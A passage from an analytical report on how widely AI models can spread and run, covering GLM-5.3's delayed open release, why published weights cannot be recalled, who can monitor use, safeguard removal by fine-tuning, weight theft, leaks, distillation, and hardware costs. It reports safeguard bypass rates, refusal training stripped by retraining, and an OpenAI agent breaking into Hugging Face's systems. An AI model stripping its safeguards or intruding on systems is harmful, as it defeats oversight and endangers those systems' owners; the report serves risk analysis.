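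No standard coding sheet combines these entries. An illustrative one for the three example models looks like this:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release level | Hosted and API | Downloadable since 28 August 2026; also hosted | Downloadable since 14 August 2026 |
| Terms | OpenAI's terms of service | Close to MIT; security review for the largest hosts | Allow free commercial use |
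| Identity check | Account; stricter for the most sensitive cyber uses | None to download | None to download |
| Regional limits | OpenAI's list of supported countries | None in the licence | None known |
| Independent hosts | None | At least one (Featherless) | Anyone may host; count needed |
| Can the developer revoke access? | Yes | Only on its own service | Only on its own service |

The last two columns are almost identical, even though the two models need very different hardware. The analyst has to measure availability and hardware requirements separately before combining them.

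### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without releasing the weights. DoNews reported that Z.ai made the model available that day to everyone on its coding subscription and through several other companies' coding tools. Subscriptions started at $18 a month. For two weeks, the public could use GLM-5.3 only on machines whose operators could monitor their use and stop it.

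Z.ai added several controls to this hosted version, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It also let selected security partners work with the model in what Axios called "controlled environments". Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

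Sources disagree about when the delay ended. noze and Featherless give 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. But IT之家 reported on 29 August that Z.ai had announced the download the evening before, and Cornelißen also gives 28 August. The most likely explanation is that Z.ai created the page on 25 August and opened it to the public three days later. An analyst measuring how quickly people copied the model should record both dates, because three days is a fifth of the delay.

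A delay can give the developer time to strengthen the safeguards. Z.ai said it wanted to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping its value for defence, according to DoNews. That is difficult because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws. Cornelißen thought outsiders could not judge what the two weeks had achieved. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The testers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, the result suggests that the extra work on safeguards achieved little.

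Defenders can also use the time to repair software. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Around the launch, they had disclosed 53 and were keeping the other 2,383 secret. Maintainers would have had to fix 170 a day to repair all of those before the weights came out. Many flaws were therefore probably still unfixed by the time anyone could download the model used to find them.

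Anthropic allowed much more time. It gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models of similar ability had arrived by September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even a head start that long does not help users who never install the repaired version, and the criminals in the earlier browser example target people who have missed the latest update.

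Outside testing takes time as well. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber ability came out on 17 September, 20 days after the public release. A two-week delay would have been too short for either assessment, even if CAISI had received the weights on the first day of the delay. Solaiman wrote that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years.

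Withholding weights can hinder defenders. Axios reported that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, guardrails prevented leading American models from helping with the investigation, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. A defender who is not on a list of approved partners has to wait for the weights or rely on an older model.

### Why publication cannot be undone

Downloaded weights work without any contact with the company that made them. If Z.ai deleted its download page, it would only stop new downloads from that page. Existing copies would still run, and their holders could make more copies with no loss of quality. Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

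Outsiders began publishing new versions of GLM-5.3 almost immediately. By 2 September, noze had found versions in several compressed formats, including three independent ones in the same format. Z.ai's download page soon listed 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones. To withdraw the model, Z.ai would need the cooperation of everyone who had posted or downloaded one of these versions.

Safety updates have the same limitation. If OpenAI finds that GPT-5.6 Sol answers a dangerous question, it can change the service, and every customer gets the new version with their next request. Özcan and colleagues say that open weights come with "no undo button". Z.ai can publish a safer GLM-5.3, but people who prefer the old version can keep it.

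A download site can still remove a dangerous version, which makes it harder for casual users to find, and hosts can stop serving it. These steps may considerably reduce the number of new users. They are worth recording as ways to slow the model's spread, but not to recall it.

### Who can still see and stop the use

Control over an open-weight model depends on where each user runs it:

| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | Who can stop the use |
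|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
| Independent host | The host | The host |
| Rented cloud machines | Normally only the user | The cloud company, by closing the account |
| User's own hardware | Only the user | Nobody from a distance |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears only in the first row unless someone steals it, while GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B can appear in all four. Spread is completely uncontrolled only in the last row. Rented machines are an intermediate case because the cloud company usually knows who is paying and how many processors they use, but not what they ask the model.

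Hardware needs affect which rows a given actor will use. The lone user can run Qwen3.8-27B at home, where nobody can intervene. The criminal group will probably rent machines for GLM-5.3 or pay a host, so the rental company or host could still close its account. If their general scores are a guide, GLM-5.3 is the more dangerous model for a browser attack, but this group's use of it may also be easier to interrupt.

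Being able to stop one account is less useful if the user can go to another host. If ten hosts serve a model and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing a customer known to be criminal, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The customer needs only one host to accept, so the least careful host matters more than the average one. Real hosts don't decide independently, since they may share warnings or copy each other's rules, but the coding sheet should still record the number of hosts.

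Analysts should also record whether a host actually monitors requests for misuse, as well as whether it could. A host that keeps no records of requests could detect misuse in principle but will not do so. Useful details include how long a host keeps its logs, whether anyone reviews them, and how quickly it acts on a complaint. Hosts often don't publish these details, in which case "unknown" is a better entry than a guess.

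### Whether safeguards survive further training

Anyone who holds a model's weights can deliberately remove its refusal training. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary users accidentally damaged a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that last. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can be kept from learning dangerous material. They reasoned that refusal training hides knowledge but leaves it in the weights, so a little further training can bring it back, whereas a model that never read about a subject has to learn it from the beginning.

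Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and a second program judged which to drop. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training. The researchers then attacked the models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of safeguard, and they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

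The protection has a large gap, because filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request or through a search tool. The models were also far smaller than GLM-5.3, and a larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology in its training data.

Filtering training data would probably do less to prevent cyber misuse. A model needs programming knowledge to exploit software, and few developers would sell a coding model trained without any material on programming errors. GLM-5.3 also gained its extra cyber ability over GLM-5.2 through further training on tasks after the initial training, so removing documents from the original data would not have prevented the gain.

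Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it assumed that the model's safeguards would fail. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack, then measured the result. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level in both areas. It was slightly more capable in biology than the best of the other open-weight models.

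This kind of test is much more useful to an analyst than a refusal rate, because it estimates what a determined user could get out of the weights. But it estimates the worst case only as of one date. The testers' great skill and ample computing power made the test demanding, but people can keep modifying a published model for years with methods that nobody had in 2025. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in finding the model safe to release.

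Claims of durability need particular care. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests behind two published defences and found that small changes to the test could make a defence that had looked strong fail. A coding sheet entry should therefore describe the test instead of just recording "tamper-resistant". For the filtered models, for example, the entry could be "resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of biological text; no protection if the user supplies the information". For GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues give a bypass rate for the safeguards as released, and anyone who retrains the model can be expected to bypass them at least as often.

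### Unauthorised copies of a closed model

The sheet lists no independent hosts for GPT-5.6 Sol, but some could appear if someone steals or leaks the weights. A rival could also train a similar model on its answers. Estimates of the probability of theft or a leak, and of the cost of imitation, are more informative than a label. The label "not available" implies that none of these can happen, and "could be stolen" ignores differences in how hard models are to steal and how capable thieves are.

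#### Theft

The chance of theft depends on who is trying and how well the developer protects the weights. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from RAND, identified 38 ways to attack an AI company's weights and grouped attackers into five categories:

| Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
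| 2. Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4. Leading state cyber unit, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5. Leading state cyber unit, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND paired these attacker categories with five security levels. A company at level 3 can probably stop attackers up to category 3 but not a state. Protecting against category 5 would take years of further investment.

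An analyst who knows a company's security level can therefore give each actor a rough chance of success. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company is at level 3 and the chance that a weight theft succeeds within a year is 1% for a criminal group and 20% for a determined state. Over three years, these chances rise to about 3% and 49%. Companies have good reasons not to publish the detail needed for accurate figures. Still, a single overall "theft risk" would describe neither actor well, because their chances of success differ so much.

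How far a stolen model spreads also depends on what the thief does with it. A state has little reason to share a model it steals, because secrecy gives it an advantage and releasing the model would alert the victim. Criminals might sell it. Theft by a state could therefore add only one holder, whereas a single post on a file-sharing site could make the model available to millions of people.

#### Leaks

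Weights are more likely to leak when more people hold them. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to a large number of approved researchers in 2023, and they spread online within a week. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman.

If each holder has the same small chance p of leaking the files, and n people hold them, then:

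chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who holds the weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with ten holders and 63% with 1,000. The formula assumes that people act independently, which is not quite right, since one careless company policy can affect everyone who works there. Still, sharing weights with a thousand trusted people can be much riskier than sharing them with any one of those people. Developers can keep the number of holders small by letting partners use the model on the developer's machines without giving them the files.

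We cannot estimate the usual value of p from LLaMA and Stable Diffusion. They are famous because they leaked, and nobody keeps a list of the restricted models that did not. Both developers also intended a fairly wide release, so their precautions may have been lighter than those around a closed model today.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce part of the other model's ability. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. A competitor can do it through ordinary accounts, without access to the weights. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling its models, but it did not publish how much distillation had taken place.

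Anthropic gave figures in February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, control of a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

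That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in ordinary work. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. It used details attached to the requests to trace some traffic to named researchers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

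Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused, and it used the accusation to argue for export controls. Its count of exchanges is stronger evidence than its view of how much the competitors gained, because it had the traffic records. It said their progress depended "in significant part" on American models but gave no measurement of the ability they gained.

DeepSeek's authorised distillation of its own model shows how much ability can transfer to a smaller one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its reasoning model, R1. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%. The same 32-billion-weight model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error without R1's examples. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion weights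 scored 28.9%, so the result depends heavily on the size of the smaller model.

Outsiders probably gain less by training on a closed model's outputs. DeepSeek could train its small models on R1's complete reasoning, but companies often hide most of their models' reasoning from customers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Training on answers to a narrow set of questions can also produce a model that seems closer to the original than it is. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style well enough to impress human judges, but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT in factual knowledge or on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

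The cost is just as uncertain. Suppose the buyer pays $15 per million output tokens for 16 million exchanges, ignoring input costs. If each answer has 500 tokens, the bill is $120,000. If each has a plausible 10,000 tokens for long coding tasks, the bill is $2.4 million. The buyer must also pay for training and the staff to run it, and needs a reasonably good model to start from. An analyst should therefore give a price range for reaching a stated score on a stated test, such as 50% on ExploitBench, rather than a price for "copying Claude".

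Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because the new developer chooses the training data and has no reason to include refusals it doesn't want. If that developer then publishes the weights, anyone can download part of the closed model's ability, even though the closed model's own weights stayed private.

None of these routes looks attractive to a criminal group with $20,000. Its budget is far below RAND's $1 million figure for a crime syndicate, and it could not afford even the lowest distillation cost in the example. It would do better to open an account under a false name or use GLM-5.3. A state could try all of the routes to GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time, so the state's line on the coding sheet needs a probability of theft, a probability of a leak by someone it has recruited, and a cost range for distillation.

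## Calculating the hardware a model needs

Anyone can download GLM-5.3 or Qwen3.8-27B, but the two models need very different machines. An analyst can estimate what each one needs from a few published numbers, without running either. The analyst calculates the memory the weights take up, the memory a conversation takes up, and how fast the machine can produce tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI keeps the model's size secret.

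### Memory for the weights

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so:

memory for weights, in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB of memory, more than the 32 GB on the largest gaming cards. At 4 bits it takes 13.5 GB.

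To get from 16 bits to 4, a quantisation program splits the weights into small blocks, finds a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels on that scale. The files are larger than the formula predicts because the scales take up space and people who quantise models usually leave the most sensitive parts at a higher precision. Hugging Face's *we quantized Qwen3.8-27B and compared it with community GGUFs* lists versions made on the day the model was released. The smallest, nominally 1-bit, was 8.5 GB, an average of 2.5 bits per weight. NVIDIA Developer Forums' *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound* describes a version that mixes 4-bit weights with more precise ones and takes 20.8 GB, about 50% more than the formula gives for 4 bits.

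GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them plus one that is always active. All 256 still have to be in memory because the next token may use different ones. The memory calculation therefore uses the total number of weights, while the speed calculation further down uses only the number active for each token.

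Published totals for GLM-5.3 differ slightly. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* counts 753 billion weights in the files of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, but gives Z.ai's headline figure as 744 billion. The difference is probably an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up output. Based on the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists, each expert has about 37.7 million weights, so the layer's 257 experts total 9.7 billion. That is slightly more than the gap of about 9 billion, so the explanation fits only roughly. The larger total is the right one for calculating memory if the user loads the extra layer.

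| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, by formula | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B, actual files | | 28.9 GB | 20.8 GB (mixed version) |
| GLM-5.3, by formula | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| GLM-5.3, actual files | About 1,500 GB | About 756 GB | 450–465 GB |

The 8-bit file size for GLM-5.3 comes from JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*. The 4-bit files come from two groups and are about a fifth larger than the formula gives, because the versions described in SGLang's *GLM-5.3* guide and vLLM's *GLM-5.3* recipe reduce only the experts to 4 bits. Cornelißen's minimum of 217 GB works out at 2.3 bits per weight, so it must refer to one of the most heavily compressed copies.

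### Memory for the conversation

When a model chooses its next token, it takes account of all the earlier ones. To avoid recalculating everything each time, it stores two lists of numbers for every token in every attention layer. One is a key, which later tokens use to judge whether this token is relevant to them, and the other is a value, which holds the information they take from it. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. It grows with every token of the prompt and the answer:

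cache per token, in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several searches that a layer runs in parallel, and its width is how many numbers it stores per token.

Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* gives the dimensions of Qwen3.8-27B's predecessor: 64 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head width of 256. At two bytes per number, the formula gives a cache of 262,144 bytes per token. The model accepts up to 262,144 tokens, so a full cache would take 69 GB, more than the 16-bit weights.

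That answer is four times the correct figure, because only 16 of the 64 layers use standard attention. The other 48 keep a running summary whose size doesn't grow with the text. With 16 layers in the formula, the cache is 65,536 bytes per token and 17 GB when full. If Qwen3.8-27B has the same layout, a 32 GB card could hold the theoretical 13.5 GB of weights and a full cache, with little room to spare.

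On a given card, a larger model file leaves less memory for text. If the inference program itself needs 2 GB, the 20.8 GB file leaves 9.2 GB free on a 32 GB card, enough for about 140,000 tokens, and 1.2 GB on a 24 GB card, enough for about 18,000.

The formula fails much more badly for GLM-5.3. SemiAnalysis lists 78 layers and 64 attention heads with a width of 256, which would give 5.1 MB per token and over 5 TB for the full window of about a million tokens. But GLM-5.3 stores one compressed list per layer in place of separate keys and values for each head. The list has 576 numbers (512 for content and 64 for position), so the sum becomes:

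78 × 576 × 2 bytes = about 90,000 bytes per token

A full window then takes 94 GB, or 47 GB if the user stores the cache at 8 bits. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) cites tests in which an 8-bit cache preserved more than 99% of accuracy on standard benchmarks.

Even this corrected figure can understate the hardware a model needs. The vLLM recipe says that the 8-bit model fits on eight of NVIDIA's H200 processors, which have 141 GB each, but recommends eight B200s, with 180 GB each, for the full context window. The H200s have 1,128 GB in total and the weights take 753 GB, but the remaining memory is probably too small because a compressed cache can't be divided among processors by attention head, so in the usual setup each processor keeps a complete copy. Each H200 holds 94 GB of weights and has 47 GB left, which the 8-bit cache would fill, leaving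 no working memory. A B200 has 86 GB left after its share of the weights.

Analysts therefore need the model's configuration file as well as its size, and should check whether the model uses standard attention, since many recent ones do not. For GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, Hugging Face's *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF* reports a cache of only 1.55 GB for 131,000 tokens.

### Checking two published figures

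In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware that two large open-weight models need. Checking their figures is a useful exercise because two of them are inconsistent.

The first is for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. They put its size at about 1.3 TB at 8 bits and 2.5 TB at 16 bits, and recommended eight H200s. But eight H200s have 1.13 TB of memory, so a 1.3 TB model would not fit. The formula gives 0.67 TB at 8 bits and 1.34 TB at 16 bits. Somebody seems to have mistaken the 16-bit size for the 8-bit size, then doubled it to get the 16-bit figure.

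The recommended hardware was still right, with about 0.46 TB of memory to spare. But a reader who used the wrong model size to plan a purchase or judge who could afford DeepSeek V3 would conclude that it needs a second server. At the quoted price of $32,000 per H200, that would add $256,000 in processors.

The second figure is a cache of 123.05 GB for Llama 3.1 405B with a full window of 128,000 tokens. Meta's published design has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head width of 128, which gives:

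2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 128,000 tokens = 66 GB

With 16 heads, the same sum comes to 132 billion bytes, or exactly 123.05 gibibytes (GiB). A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte. The calculation therefore almost certainly used 16 heads. The 16 may come from a copy of the model prepared for 16 processors, with each head listed twice.

The error changes the result by one processor. Solaiman and colleagues added the cache to 810 GB of 16-bit weights and calculated that the model needs 12 H100s, which have 80 GB each. With the smaller cache, the total is 876 GB, which fits on 11 with 4 GB left over. But their rule of thumb that inference takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone gives 972 GB, which requires 13 processors. An estimate like this is only accurate to within a processor or two.

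People often confuse GB and GiB. In a Hugging Face discussion of GLM-5.2, someone pointed out that a chart of file sizes was really in GiB, and the person who replied promised to relabel it. A 7% error hardly matters for a model small enough to run on a phone, but for GLM-5.3 at 8 bits it is over 50 GB.

### How fast the model can run

For each new token, the processor has to read every weight it uses from memory. With a single user, that reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth (the amount of data the memory can deliver per second) sets a limit:

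maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights read per token

Qwen3.8-27B uses all its weights for every token. An RTX 5090, the top gaming card, has a memory bandwidth of about 1.8 TB per second, which limits it to 133 tokens per second with 13.5 GB of weights and 87 with the 20.8 GB file. A laptop whose ordinary memory delivers 100 GB per second could generate at most seven tokens per second.

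Mixture-of-experts models are much faster for their size because they use only some of their weights for each token. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF* describes a model that stores 35 billion weights but uses only 3 billion per token. At 4 bits it needs 17.5 GB of memory, more than the 27-billion-weight model, but reads only 1.5 GB per token, so the same laptop can generate at most 67 tokens per second. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its weights per token, so at 8 bits it reads about 40 GB per token, whereas a conventional model of the same size would read 753 GB.

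GLM-5.3 can get past this limit because its extra layer drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass through its weights. SemiAnalysis reports that the best version of this method averaged about 5.5 tokens per pass in Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.2. Speed rises by less than 5.5 times, because different tokens need different experts and the processor has to read more weights in each pass. Hosts also share each reading of the weights among many users, which lowers costs a great deal.

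More often, real speeds are well below the limit. In *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200*, Potanin (2026) tested several large open-weight models over one weekend on a borrowed machine with 96 GB of fast memory and 480 GB of slower memory. The models' experts were in the slower memory, and the parts every token needs were in the fast memory. MiniMax M2.7, with 10 billion active weights, ran at 30 tokens per second. Kimi-K2.5, with 32 billion active weights and 3-bit quantisation, ran at 17.

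The file sizes imply that Kimi-K2.5 had to read a little over three times as many bytes per token, but it was only 1.8 times slower. Some of the work for each token, such as moving data between the two kinds of memory, doesn't shrink in proportion to the active weights. The formula is therefore better at ranking models by speed than at predicting how much their speeds will differ.

Potanin also ran a 4-bit version of Kimi-K2.5. It was 30% larger than the 3-bit version, so by the formula the speed should have fallen by about 23%, to 13 tokens per second, but it fell by more than half, to 7.9. The file was 622 GB and the machine had 576 GB of memory in total, so part of the model probably had to stay on disk, which is far slower than memory. A model that almost fits in memory can therefore be a much worse choice than a smaller version that fits.

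Knoop and Holtmann tested three gaming cards from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, using 79 combinations of card, model, precision and workload. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, at 4 bits with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and eight requests at once:

| Card | Memory | Price in January 2026 | Total tokens per second | Wait for first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $500 | 115 | 9.7 seconds |
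| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $900 | 211 | 5.2 seconds |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $2,000 | 411 | 0.45 seconds |

On the RTX 5090, the 4-bit version was only 1.6 times as fast as the 16-bit one, although its weights are about a quarter the size. With long prompts and several users, the card also spends time reading the cache and processing the prompts, and smaller weights speed up only part of that work.

### What quantisation does to accuracy

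At 4 bits the average loss is usually small. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, Qwen3-8B dropped from 77.3% to 75.1% on a test of general knowledge and from 89.0% to 87.1% on school mathematics problems. The loss also depends on the method used. Google's Gemma3-12B scored 82.5% on the mathematics problems at 16 bits, 82.0% with one 4-bit method and 78.9% with another, faster one.

The 16-bit version of Gemma3-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, didn't fit on any of the study's machines, so there were no 16-bit scores to show how much quality the 4-bit version had lost. People who can only run the smaller version of a model often can't make this comparison either.

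Short tests may also understate the effect of quantisation on long tasks. If an attack takes 100 steps and quantisation lowers the model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%, its chance of completing all 100 falls from 37% to 13%. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true effect should be smaller. Still, a loss of one or two points on a school mathematics test does not show that a quantised model will be almost as good as the original at developing exploits.

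The losses grow below 4 bits. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3* guide reports a "top-1 accuracy" of about 81% for its 2-bit version and 76% for its 1-bit version. This presumably measures how often the compressed model's first choice of token matches the original's, not how well it performs on a task. Many mismatches will be harmless changes of wording, but a wrong memory address can make an exploit fail. Z.ai's ExploitBench score may therefore not hold for the 217 GB copy.

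Experience with heavily compressed models is mixed. Potanin asked each model to write an app that lets users log in and count the kangaroos they see each day. The 3-bit Kimi-K2.5 produced the most complete app, ahead of models that had done better on published coding tests. Each model got only one attempt at this one task, so luck may have played a large part. A Hugging Face user who ran Qwen 3.6 27B at 3 bits got a comfortable 20 tokens per second but found that the model couldn't handle the tasks very well. Large models may tolerate compression better than small ones, but two anecdotes are not enough to establish this.

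### When a model runs but is of little use

A model that runs on a gaming PC can still take about a quarter of an hour to answer. *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, by SlavikF, describes running a 3-bit copy of GLM-5.2 on one gaming card and a large amount of ordinary memory. The machine took 85 seconds to read a 1,312-token prompt and nearly 13 minutes to write a 3,225-token answer, at 4.2 tokens per second.

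Whether that is fast enough depends on the use. *CONSUMERBENCH* (Gu, Kadekodi and colleagues, 2025) sets targets for a chatbot on a personal computer based on how fast people read. The first token should appear within one second, and at least four tokens per second should follow. SlavikF's machine only just reaches four tokens per second, and its first token arrives more than a minute late.

This speed is far too slow for the work that matters most for cyber misuse, in which a model works alone for a long time. On Z.ai's private coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 wrote about 50,000 tokens per task at its middle effort setting and 75,000 at the highest. At 4.2 tokens per second, those tasks would take more than three hours and nearly five hours, respectively.

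Slow reading can be an even bigger problem than slow writing. Another Hugging Face user ran Qwen 3.6 27B at 4 bits on a laptop whose graphics card had 12 GB of memory, too little for the whole model. The model read 7.2 tokens per second and wrote 4.7. The user estimated that it would need half an hour just to read the standing instructions of a coding agent, a program that lets the model edit files and run commands by itself. That implies instructions of about 13,000 tokens. The 24 GB card in the earlier example had room for 18,000 tokens, so these instructions would leave only 5,000 for the work itself.

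Longer prompts slow a model down even when they fit in the graphics card's memory. Knoop and Holtmann report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced at least 319 tokens per second in total on one RTX 5090 with 8,000-token prompts, 203 with 16,000 and 100 with 32,000. It needed a second card for 64,000-token prompts.

A model sometimes runs slowly because of a setting. Potanin's first runs of Kimi-K2.5 stalled for minutes. Potanin at first blamed a lack of memory, but the cause was that the coding program had set the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to zero. Raising it to the developer's recommended value fixed the problem. An analyst who had stopped at the first attempt would have recorded the model as unusable on that machine.

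A deployability record should include the name of the machine, the model's precision, the usable length of text, the reading and writing speeds, and the task for which those speeds are adequate.

### Hardware tiers and prices

No standard set of tiers exists. This one sorts machines by how much memory they can give to a model:

| Tier | Memory | Price | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | A few GB | Nothing extra for an owner | Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights (1.9 GB at 4 bits) |
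| Laptop | 16–32 GB, shared with other programs | Nothing extra for an owner | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 4 bits on the larger ones |
| One gaming card | 16–32 GB | $500–2,000 for the card (January 2026) | Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits on the larger ones |
| Workstation | 128–512 GB | About A$11,000 for a 256 GB Mac Studio (April 2026) | GLM-5.3-Flash at 3 bits; GLM-5.3 at its smallest |
| Eight-processor server | 1,128 GB | $256,000 for eight H200s (early 2025) | GLM-5.3 at 8 bits |
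| Cluster of two servers | 2,256 GB | $512,000 for sixteen H200s (early 2025) | GLM-5.3 at 16 bits |

The gaming card prices come from Knoop and Holtmann, the Mac price from Potanin, and the H200 prices from Solaiman and colleagues. The gaming card and H200 prices don't include the rest of the machine.

The lone user with a $3,000 gaming PC could afford an RTX 5090 at the January price and have $1,000 left for everything else. The criminal group's $20,000 is far too little to buy a server for the 8-bit GLM-5.3, so the group would have to rent to run the full model. It could instead buy a 256 GB Mac Studio and run a heavily compressed copy at a bearable speed. In a Hugging Face post that compared GLM-5.2 with two closed models, a similar machine ran a 1-bit copy at about 21.6 tokens per second. This would give the group privacy, but the compressed model would be less capable by an unknown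 amount.

Small changes in a model's size make the most difference in the workstation tier. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights and uses 18 billion of them per token. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash* states that the model outperforms GLM-5.2 and needs 102 GB of memory for a 1-bit version or 128 GB for a 3-bit one. The Hugging Face page for another copy, compressed to about 2 bits per weight, gives settings for a 24 GB gaming card with 64 GB of ordinary memory, which many hobbyists could put together.

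Prices need a date because they can change quickly. Memory chips were in short supply in 2026, so prices from January or earlier are probably too low for someone buying in December. If ordinary memory rose from $5 to $15 per GB, the 64 GB in a good gaming PC would cost $640 more, and the 384 GB in SlavikF's machine would cost $3,840 more. A shortage therefore mostly deters people who want to run a very large model on ordinary memory, and has little effect on anyone who already owns the machine.

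The number of machines in use is harder to establish than the price. Valve's monthly survey of people who use its game shop, Steam, reports the share of participants who have each graphics card, not the number of machines, so an analyst has to assume a total to get a count. For example, if there were 100 million gaming PCs and 2% had a card with at least 24 GB (both figures are invented), two million machines could hold a 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B. Counting owners also understates access, because people can rent cards. Knoop and Holtmann rented the ones they tested through Vast.ai, a marketplace where people hire out their graphics processors.

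A limit on computing power does not necessarily limit who can run a finished model, because the first requirement for a chip is enough memory. The vLLM recipe lists both the H20 and the H200 as suitable for GLM-5.3. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with much less computing power to comply with American export rules, but the version in the recipe has the same 141 GB of memory as the H200. The SGLang guide also gives settings for processors from NVIDIA's rival AMD.

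GPU memory improves fairly slowly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit computing power doubled every 1.4 years. If gaming cards followed the same trend, it would take about nine years for the largest to grow from 32 GB to the 217 GB that GLM-5.3 needs at its smallest. Models of a given capability are shrinking much faster. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and before the end of the year GLM-5.3-Flash had surpassed it with less than half as many weights.

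## Calculating what it costs to run a model at scale

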